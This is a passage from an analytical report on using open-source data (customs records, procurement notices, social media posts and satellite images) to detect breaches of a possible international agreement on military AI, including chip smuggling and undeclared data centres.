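The main evidence that these methods work is that the US government later took action against companies they had identified. NTI reports at least ten such companies in its study, but "as many as ten" in its press release, *Machine Learning Boosts Capacity to Expose Illicit Nuclear Trade, New Study Finds*. According to Physics Today, six came from the Pakistani network search and four from the autoencoder. Most were therefore found by following suppliers and investigating companies, before the machine learning trials began.

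The Commerce Department put all ten on the Entity List, which covers foreign companies, organisations and people whose activities it considers contrary to American national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them specified goods. A listing is one government's administrative decision that there is enough cause for concern to restrict trade, and it falls well short of a court's finding that the company broke the law or supplied a weapons programme.

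Some agreement between the analysts and the department was also likely from the start. The Pakistani search began from the US and Japanese lists and looked for companies that behaved like those already on them. The department was looking for similar companies. Wisconsin Project's *Sidestepping Sanctions* describes how the department listed nearly 100 Pakistani entities, most of them state-controlled, after the country's 1998 nuclear test, and turned to private trading firms from 2014. The listings are not an independent check on the C4ADS leads if officials used those leads. Agreement reached independently would be more impressive, but it would show only that both groups found the same companies suspicious.

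Counting the four listings does not give the precision of the 50 leads, because the unlisted companies may be innocent, or officials may not have noticed them or may have preferred to keep watching. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who had no part in the study, told Physics Today that machine learning had proved useful in "certain limited cases". He doubted that the benefits clearly outweighed the costs or that the technology was ready for wide use. His view seems fair, since the study shows that software can help experts find good leads, but not how many offenders it misses.

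### Following AI chips

Advanced chips are the AI parts most like nuclear equipment, because they are expensive and few companies design them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments search customs data for imports well beyond what a region's declared data centres need. If those data centres need 50,000 chips and the region imports 80,000, someone would have to account for the other 30,000, perhaps using a register of each chip's owner.

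Such a comparison depends on customs records that identify the chips. In Defense One (2022), researchers from CSET warn that chips in transit have no easily observable signature. A box of them can be small, and they may be invoiced only as "servers". Most successes so far have come from investigators looking for breaches of US export controls, which since 2022 have restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China.

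C4ADS (2024) describes an investigation with the *New York Times*. Its analysts reviewed more than 100,000 public purchase documents and identified 12 state-affiliated Chinese buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. They also found in trade records a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers containing such chips from Taiwan and had sent similar hardware to Beijing. C4ADS took this as a sign that its methods for monitoring risky trade could also track AI hardware.

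C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) reports that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million, in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. The chips were often a few items in large orders covering many products and sellers. A state institute for communications research bought four chips of a type that the United States had restricted since 2022, and Shanghai Maritime University asked for two restricted chips and ten gaming cards to run a container terminal remotely. Another contract was for networking equipment and servers for a hospital's AI platform.

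Analysts can therefore find restricted parts even in mixed orders, as long as the documents list them. They cannot tell from the order what a buyer will do with the parts. C4ADS notes that the university behind the hospital project has indirect ties to the defence industry, and that the maritime university has supplied a design institute owned by a state shipbuilder. These ties are reasons to ask questions, but they do not show that the hospital computer is part of a weapons project.

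C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of the chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At about $30,000 a chip, the average in the university contracts, that sum would buy roughly 450 chips. With 450 chips, the hypothetical site in the previous section would need more than 17 years to reach the declaration threshold, compared with about 290 days with 10,000. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade, partly because it counted only chips that the documents named. Even so, a monitor who found these shipments would be far from finding a large undeclared training run.

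The same C4ADS investigation looked at much larger imports by Megaspeed, a Singapore company that press reports describe as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. It found a complicated ownership structure, with owners who may have ties to China. Customs records could show the size of the imports, but investigators needed company records to look for whoever controlled the business.

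Chinese import records would also miss the American chips that Chinese companies use in data centres outside China. Leading technology companies train models this way, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*.

### Small computers from crashed drones

The most revealing part of an autonomous drone may be its small onboard computer. If a drone crashes in a war, the other side can open it and look for part and serial numbers. The manufacturer may be able to say which distributor bought that batch, and the distributor may know the customer. Investigators could then apply the three-step search, starting from the wreck instead of a government list.

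Recovering a part from drone wreckage would tie it to a weapon more firmly than any bill of lading can. But private companies hold the relevant sales records, so investigators need their cooperation or a legal order. A distributor may have sold the same board to thousands of hobbyists, universities and robotics firms, and one of them may have resold it online without keeping a record. Drones that haven't flown also leave no wreckage, so this method would miss a secret stock built up in peacetime, when a treaty monitor would most want the warning.

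### What the Chinese military buys in public

Like the Indian search, CSET's studies of China begin with purchase notices. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) found that most suppliers of AI equipment to the Chinese military were private technology companies founded after 2010, not state-owned defence firms. CSET published the 343 AI-related contracts from April to November 2020 in *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*.

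CSET's *Silicon Twist* analysed 66,000 purchase records that military units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020, and found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips. American companies had designed nearly all the chips, and CSET found no contracts for Chinese-designed ones. The military may have used more than 97 AI chips, because it often buys finished AI systems from companies and universities that obtain the chips themselves. CSET doubts that controls on particular buyers can do much to prevent these indirect purchases, because there are so many possible suppliers.

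*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) is the largest study of contract awards and covers 2,857 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024. The winners included 1,560 organisations, 338 of which won at least two contracts. Of these repeat winners, 243 were firms that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions, although the state-owned companies' contracts were worth over four times as much on average. The most frequent winners were still mainly established defence suppliers.

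To sort the notices, the researchers first searched for AI-related terms, then classified each candidate in two ways, by keywords in the title and by asking a language model. They accepted the answer when the two results agreed and had a person decide when they differed. This saves a great deal of reading, but the keywords and the model can still make the same mistake. The category also covered data collection, robots and virtual reality as well as AI software, so it would suit a study of military spending better than a search for banned weapons.

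Chinese military units publish some notices to attract offers from companies they do not know. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. Many were for small projects with deadlines of a few months. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft or other airborne devices at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. The documents are no longer available online.

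The notices are therefore a good source on what the Chinese military is interested in and which companies it works with openly. However, a request does not prove that anyone delivered the product, and classified orders are missing. If China joined a ban and decided to break it, it would have good reason to place the forbidden orders in secret. The 338 repeat winners could still serve as known buyers in the three-step search, but most would be on the list for lawful work, and their suppliers' other customers would come under suspicion only because they share a supplier.

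Even public procurement notices can be hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls* reports that WireScreen, a business-intelligence firm, found that Chinese military bodies had sought restricted Nvidia chips between 2019 and 2025. Some notices gave only technical specifications, so a search for product names would have missed them. Other methods can just as easily overcount chip purchases. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* matched Nvidia's partner companies with procurement awards from military-linked buyers, but the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products, and a partner may also sell other goods, such as desks and cables.

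### Why AI parts are harder to follow

The search for nuclear buyers worked partly because those buyers need specialised goods that few companies make. An obscure supplier of precision valves shared by two buyers may be meaningful, while a shared large electronics distributor means almost nothing. Analysts could allow for this by giving each shared supplier a weight of 1 divided by its number of customers. A supplier with four customers would then add 0.25 to the link between two buyers, and one with 10,000 customers would add 0.0001. This would keep the list of suspects from filling up with the distributor's other customers. But if the trading companies in the opening example had all bought from that distributor, it would also make the link between them negligible, and analysts would have to rely on the shared director and the similar founding dates.

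Trade records also miss parts bought from domestic suppliers. Margolin explains that new nuclear programmes have usually had to buy precision components abroad because they could not make them at home. China, by contrast, has a large electronics industry, so a drone factory there could order motors, cameras and circuit boards from elsewhere in the country without creating a customs record. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a country could evade their comparison of chip imports with declared data centres by making its own chips or using older ones. CSET found no military contracts for Chinese AI chips, but that finding dates from 2020 and is weak evidence of what a Chinese buyer could order today.

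The shortage of confirmed cases may be the hardest problem to overcome. C4ADS had 55 known buyers in Pakistan and could check some of its new suspects against later US listings. Nobody has a similar list of violators of a military AI treaty, because no such treaty is in force. Engineers could train a model on companies that broke US export controls on chips, but it would learn to find more companies like those. It might flag a university that bought a restricted chip for medical research and miss a secret drone plant that used only unrestricted parts.

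An autoencoder could be trained without examples of confirmed violators, but it works only if normal trade stays fairly stable. A factory may buy the same kinds of valves and lathes for years, whereas buyers of AI hardware change their orders whenever a faster chip comes out. An autoencoder trained on server imports from 2023 would probably flag much of the trade in 2026 as abnormal, mostly because of ordinary commercial changes.

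## Social media, job adverts and published research

A drone plant that buys all its parts from domestic makers leaves no customs records. The people involved may still reveal it in public, mostly without intending to inform a foreign government, because workers share photographs with friends, managers need to fill vacancies, suppliers want customers and scientists need to publish.

### What people give away

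The worker who took the birthday photograph in the opening example was thinking about a colleague and probably never noticed the label on the crates.

A job advert has to be more explicit to attract people with the right skills. Suppose an electronics firm in the same town advertises for 200 assembly workers, a drone test pilot and two engineers who can make image-recognition software run on small circuit boards. A reader can estimate the plant's size and opening date and guess what it will make. But a maker of crop-spraying drones might want the same staff, and an advert does not show that anyone took the job.

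Suppliers boast about their military work, especially when they want investors. Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and other business risks, reviewed five Chinese rocket firms that were moving towards stock market listings in 2026. In November 2025, one of them, iSpace, posted a video of a small guided weapon it had developed with an "unspecified unit". The firm announced that the weapon had completed medium- and long-range tests and that mass production was in sight. Earlier that year, one of its subsidiaries advertised guided munitions at a military technology exhibition.

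Scientific papers tend to list the computers and data used, because readers need this information to judge or repeat an experiment. They also tend to list the authors' employers, and often name a sponsor.

### From a post to a lead

Software can help with most of the work of turning such material into evidence. For the birthday photograph, the steps would be:

1. *Collection.* A program copies public posts from chosen accounts, places or search terms.
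2. *Translation.* Another program puts the text into the analyst's language. Slang and nicknames for equipment suffer most, so the system has to keep the original.
3. *Filtering.* A classifier scores each post for relevance and discards nearly all of them.
4. *Recognition.* One model picks out names of people, firms and products in the text. A second, an *object detector*, draws a box around each object in the picture and gives it a label and a score.
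5. *Place and time.* Street signs, hills and rooflines can be compared with maps and satellite images. Shadows help with the time, because the height of an object divided by the length of its shadow equals the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. A two-metre post with a two-metre shadow puts the sun at 45 degrees, which happens at most twice a day at a known place and date. The upload time shows only that the photographer took the picture earlier.
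6. *Linking.* The system connects the account to an employer. Kharon did something similar by hand when a rocket firm's share prospectus called a major client only "Unit D". By comparing the prospectus with government launch records and state media reports, its researchers identified the client as Spacety, a satellite company under US sanctions.
7. *Review.* An analyst opens the original post, looks for an innocent explanation and decides whether to pursue it.

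Each step can lose relevant posts. If the first six each keep 90 per cent of them, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or 53 per cent, reach the analyst. If a plant appears in three separate posts, the probability that at least one reaches the analyst is about 90 per cent. This assumes that the posts are not all lost for the same reason, such as a local name for the plant that the translation program always gets wrong.

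### Weapons in pictures from Ukraine

In *A Call to Arms*, Abedin, Bais and colleagues (2025) tested the recognition step on a Twitter account that compiles images of military equipment in the Ukraine war. They collected all 5,601 of its posts from 2022, which contained 7,060 images. In 567 of these, they drew boxes around grenades, land mines, rocket-propelled grenades, anti-tank weapons and the insignia of armed groups. This was a small set for training a detector, so they added 26,315 labelled images of tanks, aircraft, soldiers and other subjects from an existing collection.

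The team then retrained YOLO, a widely used object detector, and tested it on 3,054 images. In the results below, *precision* is the share of the model's labels that were correct, and the detection rate is for objects rather than violations.

| Object | Number in test | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 1,787 | 79.7% | 90.5% |
| Military aircraft | 1,063 | 90.5% | 86.5% |
| Military trucks | 148 | 57.1% | 68.9% |
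| Civilian vehicles | 42 | 57.6% | 38.9% |
| Insignia | 31 | 24.0% | 9.7% |

The detector did well on tanks and aircraft, which look distinctive and appeared often in the training data. It did much worse on trucks and civilian vehicles, where a monitor would most need help telling military vehicles from civilian ones. It found only three of the 31 insignia, although insignia may be the best clue to which group holds a weapon.

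Even the good scores are weak evidence of performance on pictures from a war zone. The Twitter account supplied so few of the labelled images that most of the test images must have come from the existing collection. The grenade result is also hard to interpret, because the test contained 237 grenades although the team reported labelling only 95.

Abedin and colleagues also compared the pictures with daily records of the fighting and found that the share of land-mine pictures rose four to seven days before deaths did. However, the detector had labelled only eight images from the whole year as showing mines, so a few posts on different days might have changed this result.

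The system recognised known kinds of weapon in an account whose owners had already picked out pictures of weapons. Finding a secret plant would mean searching ordinary posts, very few of which show anything military. The detector also could not have identified a new kind of weapon, because it could choose only among the 17 labels it had learned, none of which was for drones.

### Nuclear plants, disease and floods

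The project on Flickr photos of nuclear facilities also dealt with known sites. Schörnig cites a 2018 paper by Gastelum and Shead on inferring the "operational status" of such facilities, meaning whether they are running. A photograph can sometimes show this, for example through vapour rising from a cooling tower. An inspector could use the answer to check what a state says about a plant it has declared. If the plant were undeclared, the inspector would not know which of millions of photographs to examine.

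Analysts can search text for undeclared events. Holden and Holliday describe a trial by Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and Recorded Future, a company that analyses online text. A State Department fund for verification technology paid for the trial. The software processed news, social media and other web sources in several languages, extracted events and their dates, and linked mentions of the same people, places and events across documents.

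Confirmed violations of biological treaties are rare, so the team used three health events from 2012 and 2013 as stand-ins: an outbreak of H7N9 bird flu in China, a mass death of pigs near Shanghai and an outbreak of fungal meningitis in the United States. Social media carried the first reports of the bird flu, and the software roughly estimated how lethal it was from later reports of hospital admissions and deaths. The software also tracked how the Chinese authorities quickly ruled out bird flu in the pigs.

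The trial shows that software can follow an outbreak through public reports. It does not show that software would have picked out these events unprompted, because the analysts chose them in advance and all three were already public. Measuring the false-alarm rate would require running the system on months of ordinary health news and counting how often it raised an alarm over nothing. The events used as stand-ins also had more willing witnesses than a weapons programme would, since patients and doctors usually want others to know about a disease. Authorities explained the dead pigs, but in a real violation they might be the suspects.

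Tucker (2018) describes how researchers at North Carolina State University, partly funded by the US nuclear security agency, tried to combine tweets with satellite images of the 2013 Colorado floods. They matched images that showed flooding with tweets that described it and carried a location, so that each source could confirm the other.

Two weak signs can make a strong one if they are independent. If a certain kind of image is five times as likely at a secret plant as at an innocent site, and a certain kind of post is four times as likely, the two together are twenty times as likely. Everyone in Colorado knew about the floods and many people wrote about them, but a secret plant might produce the image without the post.

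### Chang Guang's paper and Iran's satellite

A recent case shows how much a company will publish about its AI work and how much still stays hidden. Chang Guang Satellite Technology runs Jilin-1, a large Chinese commercial satellite network. In July 2025, its scientists posted a paper online about an AI model for analysing the network's images.

*CGEarthEye* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports training a model for 150 days on 16 Nvidia A800 processors, using about 15 million unlabelled satellite images in which each pixel covers 0.75 metres of ground. The training program made several versions of each image by cropping it, changing its colours or hiding patches, and for places in China it added pictures of the same spot in other seasons. The model learned to describe different versions of the same scene in similar ways. Engineers could then teach it a particular task with far fewer labelled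 examples.

The team tested the model on Longhua, a district of Shenzhen. It found 83 per cent of the 253 tower cranes there, and 95 per cent of the cranes it reported were real. It also found about 65 per cent of building changes between the first and third quarters of 2023, and 86 per cent of the changes it reported were real. All the training images for these tasks came from China, so the model might do worse elsewhere.

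Cranes and buildings are civilian subjects, and the paper reports no test on military bases. However, its introduction lists "national security surveillance" among the uses of Jilin-1. An analyst who read the paper in 2025 could have learned that a satellite company with security customers had both restricted American chips and a capable image model, but not whether anyone used the model to choose targets.

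The hardware was also far too small to come under the imagined declaration duty. Even if each chip had managed the 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in the earlier example, which is more than an A800 can do, the total would have been:

16 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 150 × 86,400 ≈ 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations

That is less than a thousandth of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) had made this objection more generally in *Mind the Gap*. They argue that limits based on computation leave out current military uses of AI, and that narrow models built for one military purpose can be more effective at it than general models.

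There was also public information about TEE-01B, the satellite in the later reports. According to Kharon, a Beijing export broker called Earth Eye commissioned it, Chang Guang built it and a private Chinese rocket company launched it in June 2024. Chinese officials said it was for land surveys, disaster monitoring and mapping. On its website, Earth Eye said it had handed over one satellite in orbit to an unnamed country in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas investment programme. Iran had joined the programme in 2021, but many other countries were also members.

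Leaked Iranian military documents identified the buyer as Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It agreed in September 2024 to pay about $36.6 million for control of the satellite, according to the Irish Times' *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026), a republished Financial Times investigation. The documents listed coordinates and times, so reporters could see where commanders had pointed the satellite. It photographed Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia on 13, 14 and 15 March 2026, around the time of an attack that damaged five American refuelling aircraft. The price and the commands sent to the satellite would have been very hard to work out from anything the companies had published.

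In December 2026 the American broadcaster CNBC connected the satellite to the paper. Mint's *Nvidia chips trained AI for Iranian-owned Chinese satellite that targeted US bases* reports that a private intelligence firm called Tesari had given CNBC Chinese company filings and news reports. Chang Guang had told investors in a stock exchange filing that its detection technology was critical to "building a global database of key military targets". The filing, which the company published voluntarily, is much stronger evidence of military purpose than anything in the paper.

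The headlines claimed more than the evidence showed. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* says CNBC did not show that the satellite used any AI. The model does not run on satellites, and a company can sell a satellite without supplying the model. Business Today notes that CNBC itself said it was unclear whether the model had processed the pictures from before and after the strikes.

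Nobody has established when Chang Guang obtained the chips. The date matters because Nvidia could lawfully sell A800s to commercial customers in China for parts of 2022 and 2023, though never to military ones. Nvidia says it followed the rules. The reports also differ on who built the satellite. Clubic's *Seize puces NVIDIA ont entraîné l'IA d'un satellite acheté par l'Iran* notes that CNBC named Chang Guang and the Financial Times named Earth Eye. Kharon's account, in which one firm commissioned the satellite and the other built it, would explain the difference.

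Chang Guang is separately accused of helping Iran with satellite images. The US State Department's *Disrupting Iran's Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026) announced sanctions on four entities in May, partly for supplying satellite images that enabled Iranian strikes. VOA, the American government broadcaster, lists Chang Guang among them and says it collected images of American and allied bases to support Iranian requests. China's foreign ministry denies that its commercial satellites had any part in the strikes. Even if the accusation is true, it does not show that the AI model had a role.

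The case is weaker evidence for monitoring than it first appears. The United States had sanctioned Chang Guang in December 2023 over images for Russian forces, so investigators already had a name to start from. The paper was then public for 17 months before the CNBC report. It was easy to collect, and the delay came in connecting it with the filings and the satellite.

### What general-purpose models have changed

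The weapons detector needed thousands of labelled pictures of tanks to do well and failed on insignia, for which it had few. *Foundation models*, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, reduce the need for labelled pictures. CGEarthEye is a foundation model for satellite images. Yi and colleagues compared it with DINOv2, a free model trained only on ordinary pictures. For each test, they left both models unchanged and trained only a small addition to each.

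The general model performed almost as well as CGEarthEye. It classified 95.3 per cent of scenes correctly on one public test, against 95.8 per cent for CGEarthEye, and scored 80.2 against 82.6 at finding objects. A monitoring agency without a satellite network, or a state that wanted to build a targeting system, could therefore get much of the benefit from a model that anyone can download.

Model size mattered more on a harder set of images. With this light training, the smallest version of CGEarthEye was right 49 per cent of the time and the largest 90 per cent. Retraining all of the smallest model raised its score to 84 per cent. An agency with a modest computer might do well enough on a familiar task by fully retraining a small model, but it would need more labelled examples, and these are scarce for secret weapons plants.

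A single language model can translate a post, judge its relevance and extract the names in it, where an older system needed a separate program for each task. CSET relied partly on such a model to sort Chinese military contract notices. An *AI agent* also chooses its own next step. Given Chang Guang's name, it might search for papers by the company's staff, open a stock exchange filing, find the reference to military targets and look for the company's customers.

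Vesti.bg's *Иран атакувал бази на САЩ с китайски сателит*, a Bulgarian account of the CNBC report, says that Tesari uses AI to gather evidence. One successful investigation cannot show how often such a system misses a connection or reports a false one. A proper test would mix some firms with proven military links among many without them and ask the agent to find the linked firms. The proof would have to be newer than the model's training data, because otherwise the model might repeat links from news stories it was trained on instead of finding them through investigation.

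Reading sources faster is also risky if they are poor. Khlaaf and colleagues call open-source intelligence notorious for inaccuracy and misinformation, and criticise a defence contractor that advertised a system for automatically turning it into targeting reports. Reading posts faster would not help an analyst judge whether they are genuine, and a violator could fabricate some. An agent that reads ten copies of one false rumour may count them as ten sources unless it traces each back to its origin.

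### Silence from closed countries

Ukraine was a favourable place to try these methods. Armies have traditionally forbidden soldiers to post from war zones, but Abedin and colleagues describe how President Zelensky encouraged the use of social media to win foreign support. This produced a huge public record of the war, whereas a government with a secret weapons programme wants to keep its work out of public view.

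Tucker reported in 2018 that Iran had banned Twitter and many other networks, which drove much of its social media underground, and that North Korea had almost none. Such countries are among those that monitors most want to watch. A lack of public posts can make monitoring much less effective. Suppose 300 workers at a secret plant post publicly, and each has a 1 per cent chance in a year of sharing a revealing picture. The chance of at least one such picture is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 per cent. If censorship leaves only ten workers who post, it falls to about 10 per cent. If the plant's security officers also reduce each worker's chance of sharing such a picture to 0.1 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 1 per cent.

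The same figures determine how much analysts can infer from finding no revealing pictures. Suppose they start with a 10 per cent suspicion that a plant exists, and would be certain to find any revealing picture that was posted. After a year without one, they can lower their suspicion to about 0.5 per cent in the open country, but only to about 9 per cent in the closed one. A system that ranked countries by the number of suspicious posts would make the closed country look safer.

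Companies can also learn to disclose less. Kharon found that MinoSpace, another Chinese satellite firm, had removed the names of its customers and suppliers from its share prospectus. Researchers can lose access to data in open countries too. Abedin and colleagues collected the posts they studied through a service for researchers that Twitter has since shut down.

Hamid Krim, one of the North Carolina researchers, told Tucker that his team hoped to study nuclear sites in the West and apply what they learned to countries with little data. This could work for equipment that looks much the same everywhere, but it would work less well for hiring and photo-sharing habits, because a state that assigns workers to its plants and bans their phones doesn't produce the job adverts and staff photographs that a Western plant does.

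Tucker also mentions that posts from neighbouring countries can help, as when people in Japan tweet about tremors. An underground nuclear test can shake the ground across a border, but a workshop that loads new software onto drones causes no tremors for neighbours to report.

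## Finding undeclared data centres

Training a very large model is the only kind of covert production that needs a site on the scale of heavy industry. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the biggest systems now contain more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. Whether public data could reveal such a site if it were undeclared depends on its size and on whether anyone already knows roughly where to look.

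### What the building gives away

A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, and much of the bulky equipment that supplies the power and removes the heat stands outdoors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the features that analysts can recognise in satellite images with pixels of 50 centimetres or less.

A data centre's main hall is a very large building with a flat, pale roof. It can look like a warehouse, so analysts check what stands around it. Loading bays and lorries with no other equipment suggest a warehouse. A data hall usually has rows of backup generators, which look like thin boxes without fans, and a *substation*, a fenced yard of transformers that brings in power from the grid. It may also have cooling towers with large round fans, and sometimes gas turbines with round exhaust stacks.

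None of these features is certain to appear. Operators in hot, dry countries may put the substation indoors, and water-cooled chillers are usually indoors too. Air-cooled chillers stand outside, but their small fans show up clearly only in images with a resolution finer than 30 centimetres.

Other public sources can add to the images:

| Trace | Where an outsider might find it | What else could leave it |
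|---|---|---|
| Construction | Repeated satellite images, planning files, local news | Warehouses, factories |
| Power supply | Utility announcements, grid connection requests, new power lines | Smelters, battery plants |
| Cooling | Sharp satellite images, water permits | Ordinary data centres, chemical plants |
| Specialised components | Customs records, purchase notices, suppliers' announcements | Cloud services, scientific computing |
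| Staff | Job adverts, contractors' online profiles | Any large computing firm |

A case in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how well this can work in an open country. The AI company xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre, but photographs taken from a chartered aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The Federation of American Scientists notes that satellite images could also have revealed the turbines. But the discovery also depended on public permits and on residents who were free to object, both of which a state hiding a data centre would try to avoid.

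### From chips to megawatts

Colossus also gives a rough conversion between chips and power. It has a capacity of 200,000 chips and a published expected supply of 300 megawatts (MW), so each chip accounts for:

300,000 kilowatts ÷ 200,000 = 1.5 kilowatts

This figure includes the chip's share of the servers, networking and cooling. The table below applies it to sites of other sizes, assuming similar chips and cooling, with every chip running and performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, as in the earlier example. The last column shows how long each site would take to reach the imagined declaration threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

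| Chips | Power | Time to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 7.5 MW | 579 days |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 289 days |
| 33,000 | 50 MW | 88 days |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 29 days |
| 200,000 | 300 MW | 14 days |

The Federation's study focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may sit inside existing buildings and lack the usual outdoor equipment. A site with 10,000 chips would be well below that size but could complete an undeclared run in under ten months.

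An image gives only a rough estimate of how many chips a site holds. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates a site's power by counting its cooling units and fans. For Colossus, this gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW, or 133,000 to 333,000 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each. Even the lower figure would allow an undeclared run in about three weeks, so the uncertainty hardly matters for a site this large. It matters more for sites near the size the treaty treats as significant. Newer chips also do more computation for the same power, so an analyst who guesses the wrong generation will misjudge the site's computing capacity.

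Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers who study computing power, argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use are hard to determine from images. According to the Federation's study, satellite images can't show the chips but are still useful for making broad estimates and checking companies' claims. Judging by the Colossus evidence, these estimates are accurate enough to reveal a site several times larger than declared, but too imprecise to enforce an exact limit.

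### Checking a known site and finding a new one

The same study followed a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna announced a 100 MW data centre in October 2024. Khazna said it had broken ground, and an image from the day before supported this. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel did not seem to be nearing completion until August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its original plan to finish within 15 months was too optimistic.

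This was a check on a known site. An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows only some storage units and two fenced construction yards, which could have become almost anything. In the study's list of construction stages, the cooling equipment and substations that distinguish a data centre from a warehouse come after the foundations, steel frame, roof and walls, just before the site starts up. Building a data centre typically takes 18 to 30 months, but a monitor who did not know the building's purpose might have only the last few of those months to recognise it.

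According to the study, satellite images are not well suited to finding data centres from scratch, partly because of their cost. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, one set covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost about $144 million, and monitors would need new sets regularly.

Machine learning makes a cheaper search possible. Software could compare free images, whose pixels cover ten metres, to find large new buildings. The monitoring agency would then buy sharp images of those places only, and a second model would look for generators, fans and transformers. The agency could save more by searching only near large power lines. Chang Guang's model missed about a third of building changes even in much sharper images, so the first stage would miss some sites. Repeated images would give it further chances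 to find them. The search would also miss a data centre installed in an old factory whose exterior had not changed.

### What public maps cover

Epoch AI runs a public map of large data centres. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch's team searches satellite images, building permits and local legal documents, then lists each site's cost, power and owner. The map covered over a dozen very large sites when it opened in November 2025. AllMind's summary of the article, published under the same title, puts the map's coverage at about 15 per cent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered by then.

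A broader dataset is also incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* compiled public data on more than 500 systems worldwide from 2019 to 2025, counting any with at least 1 per cent of the computing performance of the leading system at the time. It estimates that these were only 10 to 20 per cent of the systems that exist. Owners had no duty to publish anything, and small research teams had limited time to look. Most owners of the missing systems were presumably not hiding from a treaty. An intelligence agency would find more, but a large data centre can clearly go unrecorded without any special effort to hide it.

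Epoch acknowledges that some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports or existing databases, and that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power. It began its map with the United States, where permits and local disputes give researchers a starting point, and has been widening the search to other countries. Chinese sites are also visible from space, and the Federation of American Scientists has published an image of an Alibaba data centre at Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing. But the map's method also requires local documents that connect a building to its owner, power supply and chips, and outsiders will find these harder to get in China.

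Even China's total computing power is uncertain. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by SCSP and Strider, a company that sells intelligence on such matters, cites a Chinese goal of 105 EFLOPS of AI computing for 2025. One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second. An Nvidia H100, the chip researchers commonly use as a unit, performs about 990 trillion operations a second, so the goal would equal about 106,000 H100s. But Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and that this was about a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million.

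Part of this twentyfold gap may arise because the sources count operations at different levels of precision, and a chip does far fewer operations per second at higher precision. A target also differs from an estimate of what exists. Still, a monitor who cannot estimate total capacity even roughly cannot find undeclared capacity by subtracting the declared sites from the total.

### What the proposals ask of open sources

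Public data plays a minor role in most designs for verifying AI agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sets out six layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

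Satellite images and open-source information are outside the six layers, among the supplements the paper calls "less robust". The public material includes social media posts, news and supplier documents, and would be used to pick suspect sites for inspection. This role seems realistic because it requires much less of the data than proof would. For example, a supplier's boast about a cooling contract can be a good reason to visit a building even if it would never persuade another government of a breach.

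Wasil and colleagues, writing in 2024, gave outside observation a larger role. Besides the customs comparison, they propose several methods that need little or no access to the suspected state:

- *Remote sensing.* Infrared images could reveal the heat of a data centre that looks ordinary from above. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what states report and to plan inspections. A violator might build underground or release the heat into a large body of water.
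- *Energy monitoring.* Analysts could convert a site's electricity use into an estimate of its computation. A violator might put the data centre inside a power station, where a large flow of electricity would look normal.
- *Financial intelligence.* Banks could report large or unusual purchases of AI hardware. Shell companies might hide the buyer.
- *Whistleblowers.* Governments could offer rewards, legal protection and a secure way to report. A violator might keep the workforce small and block contact with the outside.

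The precedent for energy monitoring relied on national totals. Economists have compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suggested that the growth figures were too high. But a 150 MW data centre running all year would use about 1.3 terawatt-hours of electricity, or roughly 0.013 per cent of the 10,000 or so that China consumes, which is far too little to notice. Monitors would need readings from the local grid, which Wasil and colleagues expect to get through espionage or measuring devices. Bank reports normally go to governments and stay confidential. So only the satellite images and some of the customs records on their list are open data in the usual sense.

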